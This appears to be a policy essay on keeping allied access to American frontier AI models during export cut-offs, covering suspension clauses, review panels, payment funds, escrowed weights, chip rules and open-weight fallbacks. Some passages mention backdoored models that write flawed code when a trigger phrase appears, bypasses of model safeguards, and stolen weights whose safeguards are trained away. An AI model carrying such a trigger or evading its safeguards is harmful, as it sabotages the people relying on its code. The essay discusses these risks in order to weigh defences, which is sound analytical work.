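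Notice can also help attackers. If word spreads that a model is about to be suspended because of a bypass, anyone who knows the bypass has three days to use it. The supplier could limit this by telling only a few officials in the recipient's government, but then hospitals and banks would get little benefit from the warning. For a real bypass, immediate suspension with written reasons within 24 hours is probably the best a recipient can get. A government that wanted to avoid giving notice would then call every suspension an emergency, so the agreement has to attach some penalty to declaring one.

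### Users who keep their service

Hospitals and network defenders could keep their service during a dispute if the two governments agreed beforehand on a list of them. Lutnick's letter of 26 June is good evidence that this is practical, because he did it for American institutions within two weeks of the order. A list drawn up in advance could have taken effect on the first night.

Hospitals could often manage with Anthropic's older models, which remained available throughout. Network defenders need the newest one, but the abilities that help them find flaws are the ones the supplier fears most. If even one security team on the list were compromised, the leak would be serious. The supplier must therefore be able to remove a single organisation immediately, but the clause should stop it from using that power to remove all of a country's organisations.

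Officials could also defeat the clause by taking months to approve new names, or by reserving the right to change the list at any time, as Lutnick did with his. An application could count as approved after 30 days unless the supplier gives a reason to refuse it, but a government short of reviewers would then reject anything it hadn't had time to read.

### A panel that decides within a week

Courts took years to resolve the disputes over the thrifts and the steel tariffs, but an access dispute needs an answer in days. Each government could name one member of a panel, and the chair could come from a standing list of people who already hold security clearances. The panel would decide within seven days whether one of the listed dangers existed and whether a narrower measure would have addressed it. It could not order the service restored, but a finding against the supplier would increase what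 the supplier owes.

A panel that began work on 12 June would have ruled by 19 June, 11 days before Lutnick lifted the controls. Much of the dispute was technical, and the American and British testing institutes had both already worked on Fable's safeguards, so they could have tried Amazon's technique. At the G7 lunch on 17 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Such a forum could supply the panel with testers, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

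A supplier might refuse to name a panel member, much as the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so the chair should be able to decide alone after two days. Withheld evidence is a harder problem because intelligence officers may have a source they cannot risk exposing, even to three cleared people. The agreement could let the supplier decline the review and pay the higher rate as if it had lost. The supplier would then never have to reveal a secret, but it would have reason to withhold one only if secrecy was worth more to it than the payment.

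### Money deposited in advance

Payments should start automatically when certified users lose service, without a lawsuit or a new vote in Congress. That requires a fund set up in advance that the supplier cannot access.

Iran and the United States set up such a fund in 1981, when they settled the hostage crisis. Up to 1 billion dollars of Iran's frozen money went into a security account at a Dutch bank, to pay American claimants who won their cases before a tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below 500 million dollars. The account paid out large sums to Americans because the money had left Iranian control before anyone ruled on a claim. The arrangement was weaker where it relied on Iran to refill the account. The balance fell below the minimum in 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had failed in its duty to refill it.

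An AI fund could pay out at two daily rates. The lower rate would refund fees and cover the cost of moving to another model. The higher rate would apply after the panel found against the supplier or the supplier declined review. In the earlier invented example, where a recipient pays 2 billion dollars a year, a payout of three times the daily fee for 18 days would total about 300 million dollars. That would have covered a lot of the emergency work in June, but it would not have deterred officials who believed they were preventing 5 billion dollars' worth of damage. For short interruptions, the fund is therefore more like insurance than a penalty. It becomes a deterrent only if the higher rate rises steeply over time.

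It also matters whose budget refills the fund. If the Treasury pays, the officials who order a cut-off lose nothing. American law already requires agencies to reimburse the Treasury's Judgment Fund after they lose certain contract disputes, and Congress could likewise require the Commerce Department to refill this fund. The department would surely object that this would make its staff hesitate during an attack.

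A government could evade payment by refusing to refill the fund, as Iran did, or by degrading the service instead of cutting it off. Independent testers would have to check regularly that foreign users were getting the model they had paid for. Even then, a supplier could argue for weeks over whether a drop in quality came from an official order or a faulty update.

### What the recipient owes

Chicago Policy Review argues that recipients of guaranteed access should commit in return to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on sharing that access. Canada's experience after 1999 supports this, since Washington restored the exemption only once it trusted Canadian screening.

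With hosted access, a thief who steals login details can do harm with the model without having its weights, and can perhaps distil an imitation from its answers. Certified organisations would have to secure their accounts, report a breach within a day or so, and accept limits on unusually heavy use. They would also have to promise not to resell access or lend it to partners abroad, and their own government would have to make breaking that promise an offence.

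Audits are more sensitive, because an inspector who reads conversations with a model can learn where a bank's software is weak or what a ministry is planning. Joint inspectors could see who used an account, from where and how much, but read the conversations only when both governments agreed. A supplier might find this insufficient, because the evidence of an attack would be in the conversations.

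Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June. Employers can check their workers' nationality, but excluding people on that basis can conflict with anti-discrimination law. Australian defence companies had to ask tribunals for exemptions so that they could exclude some of their own workers from American projects. In 2011 the State Department let foreign companies screen staff for close ties to restricted countries instead of excluding them by nationality. The same test would suit AI access better than a passport check, and it would also sometimes catch a citizen working for a foreign intelligence service.

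The recipient's duties need limits too. An access agreement should fix them at signature and allow changes only by consent, so that no one can add a condition later, as the US Congress did to India in 1978. If one hospital breaks the rules, the supplier should be able to suspend that hospital's access, but not access for the country's whole health service.

### If the supplier could not stop access

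A security official could fairly reply that a state unable to stop access in an emergency should not share access at all. Hosted models serve customers worldwide, so a bypass that one person finds may be in use on several continents within a day. The official may have to act on a single intercepted message, with no time to test it. Suspending access by mistake would interrupt customers' service for some weeks, but waiting by mistake could leave attackers inside a power grid, which a refund would not fix. A treaty that prevented emergency suspension would also lead the supplier to share weaker models or share with fewer countries, making the guaranteed access less useful.

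This argument is correct about the first days of an emergency, and the agreement should allow for it. The supplier could stop access immediately, on its own judgement, for up to 14 days and owe only the lower daily rate. After that, it would need the panel's approval or have to pay the higher rate. Declaring a second emergency would require new facts, because otherwise officials could declare another every fortnight.

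The argument is much weaker as a case for an unlimited power to stop access without penalty. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability, so a cut-off cannot keep a given ability out of foreign hands for long. The delay can give defenders a chance to repair their systems first, but a power with a time limit would also do that.

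The compromise would have given recipients little extra access in June, though. A fourteen-day limit starting on 12 June would have expired on 26 June, and the cut-off ended on 30 June, so ordinary foreign users would have got Fable back at most four days sooner. The main gains would have been written reasons, money, and uninterrupted service for the listed hospitals and defenders. Chicago Policy Review argues that revocation should be an emergency safeguard and not a routine instrument of leverage, and these terms would limit its use as leverage more than its use in emergencies.

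Narrow powers could also fail if a danger arises that nobody thought to list. For example, a model might turn out to help with something its developers never tested. The agreement could let the supplier suspend access over an unlisted danger of similar gravity, but for only three days, instead of 14, before the panel has to approve. The supplier would still bear some risk, which it can reduce further by holding a new model back for longer before release, when nobody yet depends on it.

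### Lithography machines and memory chips

Some recipients hold things that American AI companies need. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states exploit such positions. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs laws and officials capable of using the hub. One of the paper's main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

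A hosted American model fits both effects, and an is-informed letter lets the Commerce Department act within hours. The hubs that recipient countries control are harder to use as leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. Brookings also lists optics, wafers and measuring equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

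If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, those already installed would keep working. A new machine takes months to install and adjust, and chips then take months more to produce. American data centres might not be affected for a year or longer, while chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, who did nothing wrong, would suffer first. The Dutch could act faster by withholding spare parts and engineers, but this would hurt the same chipmakers. Cutting off memory supplies would have an effect sooner, because every new AI processor needs memory, but the processors already running Fable would go on running it. Neither measure would have had much effect within 18 days.

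Export restrictions worked better for China in 2025 than for Japan in 2019. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The companies used their stocks and found other sources, so their factories kept running, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023 after relations improved. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. Stocks were low and there were few other sellers, so the restrictions took effect quickly. Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week in May, and by July the United States had eased some of its own export controls as part of a deal.

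Unlike China, however, the allies depend on American troops and cloud services. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to even a cautious allied project with licence conditions on AI chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs or pressure through security ties. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology. Brookings therefore advises against treating lithography or memory as leverage, which would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It thinks mutual dependence should be a reason for restraint on all sides, and recommends reciprocal commitments, strategic stocks and software that can move between suppliers.

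The advice is sound for threats made during a crisis. The magnet dispute makes it less convincing as a general rule, because a supplier that knows what it could lose is more likely to show restraint. European governments would struggle to bluff anyway. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law gives the Commission about four months to examine a case and member states about two more to decide whether coercion has occurred. It also covers only pressure meant to change European policy, and Lutnick's order contained no demands on Europe.

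The parties could write their mutual dependence into the agreement, much as they do in security-of-supply arrangements, where each side already asks the other for priority. Recipients would promise to keep delivering machines and memory. If the supplier suspended access for more than 30 days and the panel ruled against it, recipients could withhold deliveries of similar value until access returned. Both sides would know the size of the response in advance, which lowers the risk of escalation. The clause would have had no effect in June, and Washington could weaken it over time by subsidising memory plants at home.

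It also depends on the right countries signing. Britain, which lobbied hardest in June, makes neither the machines nor the memory. South Korea makes the memory, but it relies on American forces to deter North Korea and would be unlikely to hold back chips if British users lost a model.

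## Keeping models and computing capacity in the recipient's territory

Penalties and review panels leave the model on computers that the supplier's companies control, so Washington could still cut a recipient off first and pay afterwards. A recipient that wants the model to keep running during a dispute has to hold more of the system itself. It could do so in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | How fast | What the recipient has left |
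|---|---|---|---|
| American-run data centre on the recipient's soil | The operator or developer, or Washington through either | Within hours | The building and machines, if it dares to seize them |
| Weights held by the recipient under licence | Nobody remotely; Washington can withhold chips, support and the next model | Months to years | The present model |
| Weights in escrow | The custodian, by refusing release; the supplier, by missing deposits | At once before release, then slowly | A copy as old as the last deposit |
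| Open-weight model | Nobody for existing copies; the developer or its government for new ones | Months to years | The present model |

### A data centre with an American operator

Hosting a model on its own territory gives a government little protection if an American company runs the data centre and an American developer owns the model. Lutnick's June order covered foreign users everywhere, so Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy of Fable in Frankfurt too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. About 70% of the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The Center concludes that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

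The host does gain machines that its police can reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One speculative idea in the paper is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

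Computing hardware in the recipient's territory could serve as collateral for a promise of access, since the host could seize it if the promise were broken. The United Arab Emirates, which has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus, might one day hold a very large amount of such collateral. But seizing the machines would not give the host a usable model if the developer kept the decryption keys, and the host would be unlikely to receive more chips.

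### A copy under licence

The US government could tell a recipient that holds a model's weights to stop using them, but it could not prevent the recipient's computers from running the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an American-led project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. The project could give the trained weights to a licensed organisation in each member state or offer members only remote access. With only remote access, a member would still depend on whoever ran the computers.

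A supplier has good reason to refuse the first option for its newest model, because it can't take the weights back if the recipient's government changes.

### Weights in escrow

Escrow is a compromise in which the supplier deposits the weights with a third party, and the recipient gets them only if its hosted access stops.

The custodian must be someone the US government can't order to withhold the weights. That rules out an American cloud company, and perhaps a foreign one with a large American business. US export rules also still apply to controlled items once they are abroad, so a Swiss custodian might need an American licence to pass the weights to a British ministry. The licence to deposit the weights should therefore also cover their release, so that permission is in place before any dispute starts.

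Encryption would reduce how much anyone had to trust the custodian. The encrypted file could sit in the recipient's data centre, with the key split into three parts, any two of which would open the file. The developer, the custodian and the recipient's testing institute would each hold one part. The recipient could not open the file alone, and the developer could not block access once the custodian agreed to release it.

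The trigger should be a fact that the custodian can check, such as listed users having no working service for 72 hours, rather than a court ruling, which Microsoft's code backup depends on. A supplier that had just suspended its service because it feared a bypass of the safeguards would object that the stored copy has the same flaw. It could reasonably insist that only listed hospitals and network defenders use the copy, with the safeguards still running. Nobody could verify afterwards that the recipient had deleted the weights, so the supplier would have to treat any release as permanent.

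Officials could also ask a company to postpone a deposit. In June they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. They approved a broad release only on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one, according to the Center for American Progress. A missed deposit would at least be a warning to the recipient while its hosted service still worked.

The recipient also needs computers to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI processors. A closed frontier model might need more processors, as well as the developer's own software to run efficiently. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds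 of millions of dollars. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 processors, enough to run 85 copies of Kimi K3 at Moonshot's recommended minimum, but researchers would have to give up their time on it.

Theft is the supplier's main worry. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief could then train away its safeguards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would enforce agreed rules and prevent anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. Such chips would make escrow much safer, but they are still a proposal. Whoever set their rules might also gain another way to switch the model off.

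### How old would the stored copy be?

If the supplier deposits its best model every six months, the stored copy will be up to six months old when access is cut off, and three months old on average. Escrow helps only while that copy is better than the best open-weight model, which the recipient could run instead.

*Open-weight models*, a page by the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, estimates that open models have been an average of four months behind closed ones in general capability since January 2026. In October, it put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. If better open models keep appearing at the same rate during a cut-off, a copy of a closed model will stay ahead of them for the length of the lag minus the copy's age when the cut-off began. A copy older than the lag at that point is already behind.

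| Age of the copy at the cut-off | General work (L = 4 months) | Cyber work (L = 6.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| New | Ahead for 4 months | Ahead for 6.5 months |
| 3 months | Ahead for 1 month | Ahead for 3.5 months |
| 6 months, the maximum | 2 months behind | Ahead for half a month |

If access were cut off in the last two months before a deposit, an open model would be better for general work than the recipient's deposited copy. With deposits every three months, the copy would always be at least a month ahead of open models in general work and 3.5 months ahead in cyber work.

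The result depends heavily on the lag. Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. ORF Middle East, a research institute, cites an American government estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek's V4. With that lag, even a six-month-old copy would be ahead of the open models.

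A few months can make a big difference in cyber work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test, on 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would notice a smaller difference.

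Suppose that escrow costs 50 million dollars a year for the custodian, the security and the developer's fee, excluding the machines, which the recipient would need for an open model anyway. If a cut-off happens once every five years, escrow has to provide 250 million dollars of benefit each time to be worth its cost. With a six-month cycle, the copy's lead over open models averages about 1.3 months in general work and 3.5 months in cyber work, taken over all possible dates and counting zero when the copy is behind. In a long cut-off, the lead would have to be worth about 190 million dollars a month in general work and about 71 million in cyber work. In an 18-day cut-off like the one in June, the copy could help for only 0.6 months, so its lead would have to be worth more than 400 million dollars a month.

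Escrow therefore makes most sense for network defenders who expect a cut-off to last several months. But a thief who stole the escrowed copy would have the same lead over everyone using free models. The supplier fears theft most when the model is good at hacking, so it would be most reluctant to deposit the models that make escrow worth paying for.

### Chips, repairs and updates

A recipient that holds the model weights still needs chips, and nearly all the best AI processors are American designs. The US government has changed its rules on these chips several times.

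In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, it required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, and to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under an American arms embargo got almost nothing, and most others faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Some allies objected to being in the capped group.

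The Trump administration announced in a press release on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It formally repealed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the 18 months between, companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

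The repeal removed the export category for model weights. That should make licensed copies and escrow a little easier, though BIS could still send a letter requiring an export licence, as it did in June.

The new rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will divert them. The rule's broader purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop restricted countries from getting round chip controls by renting computers elsewhere. That aim is legitimate, since a chip in Malaysia can train a Chinese company's model. But the rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public can comment only afterwards.

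Singapore was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, but signing evidently did not spare it the new requirement. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reported the government's reply that Singapore was "a trusted international business hub" and that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details with American officials.

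Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can. This pushes the five countries towards American-run data centres, the arrangement that the US government can stop fastest.

Installed chips keep working, but the US government still claims some control over their use. Under the new rule, a data centre that already provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

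Processors also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them in 2024, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a recipient running one model on 64 processors would have about four such failures a year. Not every failure would require a new processor, and the recipient could stock spares before a dispute. Stocking enough spares for a national service would be much harder.

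Updates are more urgent than repairs. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. If a supplier stopped sending fixes for the software around a stored model, attackers could exploit the gaps quickly and cheaply. Disconnecting the installation from the internet would reduce the danger but make the model less useful for defending networks.

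### Chinese models as a fallback

Many companies already rely on models that the US government can't withdraw. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models handled over 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024. DeepSeek's V4 cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The institute thinks such models are already good enough for most business work.

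Not all of this traffic is a fallback, though, because a customer who reaches an open model through an American website can lose access to it as easily as to Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies of the weights, keep enough computing capacity to run them, and regularly practise switching to them.

The next model may also arrive late or never. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. The delay was short, since Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cyber capability by mid-October. Leicht raises a more basic doubt about whether China would keep publishing its best models once other countries depended on them. Beijing could stop new releases for its own security reasons, much as Washington did with Fable.

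Critics warn that a developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then write flawed code. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, and no test can yet rule out a hidden instruction of this kind. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI also found signs that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models it had tested.

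Weak safeguards matter less than hidden instructions when a ministry decides whether to adopt an open model, because criminals can use the model either way. A recipient can also prevent the developer from seeing its data by running the model on its own machines. The remaining risk, sabotage, seems tolerable for summarising documents but not for writing the software that controls a power grid.

The United States could make this fallback politically difficult. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration asking it to keep the models available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement in favour of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against that position. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to scrutinise foreign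 users of Chinese models as they did buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Washington could then restrict both a recipient's first choice of model and its fallback.

### Should recipients build a model together?

Countries that distrust both suppliers could train a frontier model of their own. Leicht thinks they would fail because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and the customer revenue that funds the next model. By the time they matched today's American data centres, the Americans would have built much larger ones. He worries most that the project would fail slowly. Ministers would keep hearing that it was going well and put off negotiating for imports until it was too late. They might also make public bodies use an inferior national product. He prefers imports, with Mistral as a shared European fallback.

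In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by Oxford University's AI governance centre, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) agree that a mid-sized country can't reach the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. But they believe a multinational partnership could reach the frontier within a few years by pooling computers, researchers and specialised data. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They also see a market for especially reliable models. As precedents for such a partnership, they cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

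*Access is Not Safety*, by the Sweden-based researchers Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, adds the safety argument that even guaranteed access would give Sweden no say in how developers train their models or how fast they proceed. Members of a partnership would have a say, although the researchers admit that this alone would not make the partnership cautious. They think countries could share the work through distributed training, in which data centres in different places train one model together. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques for this at the scale of the largest models.

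Leicht has the stronger case on scale. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, already has some 550,000. The gigafactories together would have somewhat fewer than Colossus 2. The talent figure is also less encouraging than it seems, because it includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work for American companies. The partnership would still have to import its chips, which would leave it exposed to rules like November's.

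But a joint model could be useful without reaching the frontier. If it were as good as the best Chinese open model, the participating countries would have a fallback they could inspect, and they could decide for themselves when to train the next one. Leicht's plan for a shared Mistral is close to this proposal, so the dispute is partly about ambition and cost. A joint project would also need a rule on who may stop it, and Urenco's system of shared control offers one.

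### A switch left out of the satellites

The United States has already given up one power to degrade a service that foreigners depend on. In the 1990s, under a policy called Selective Availability, it deliberately made the civilian Global Positioning System (GPS) signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the satellites could still do it, so foreign users had to trust his successors not to resume it. In September 2007 the White House announced that the Pentagon would stop buying satellites with that capability. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, this would make the 2000 decision permanent.

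An AI supplier could do something similar by delivering an installation that never needs to contact its maker and has no expiry date or remote shutdown.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because Washington gave up something it no longer valued much. Satellite Today's *Pentagon To End Selective Availability* (2007) reports that the United States stopped degrading the signal worldwide only after announcing that it could do so in chosen areas. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who chaired the government's advisory board on GPS, could not imagine any situation where the old method would be credible, according to GovExec's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). The change was also slow, since the first satellite of the new type did not launch until December 2018. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, and Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to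 the mere possibility that Washington could deny the service.

The US government might hand over model weights on similar terms once open-weight models had caught up and stealing the weights would do little extra harm. By then most recipients could download an equally good model for free, though a ministry that refused to run Chinese models might still want the American one.
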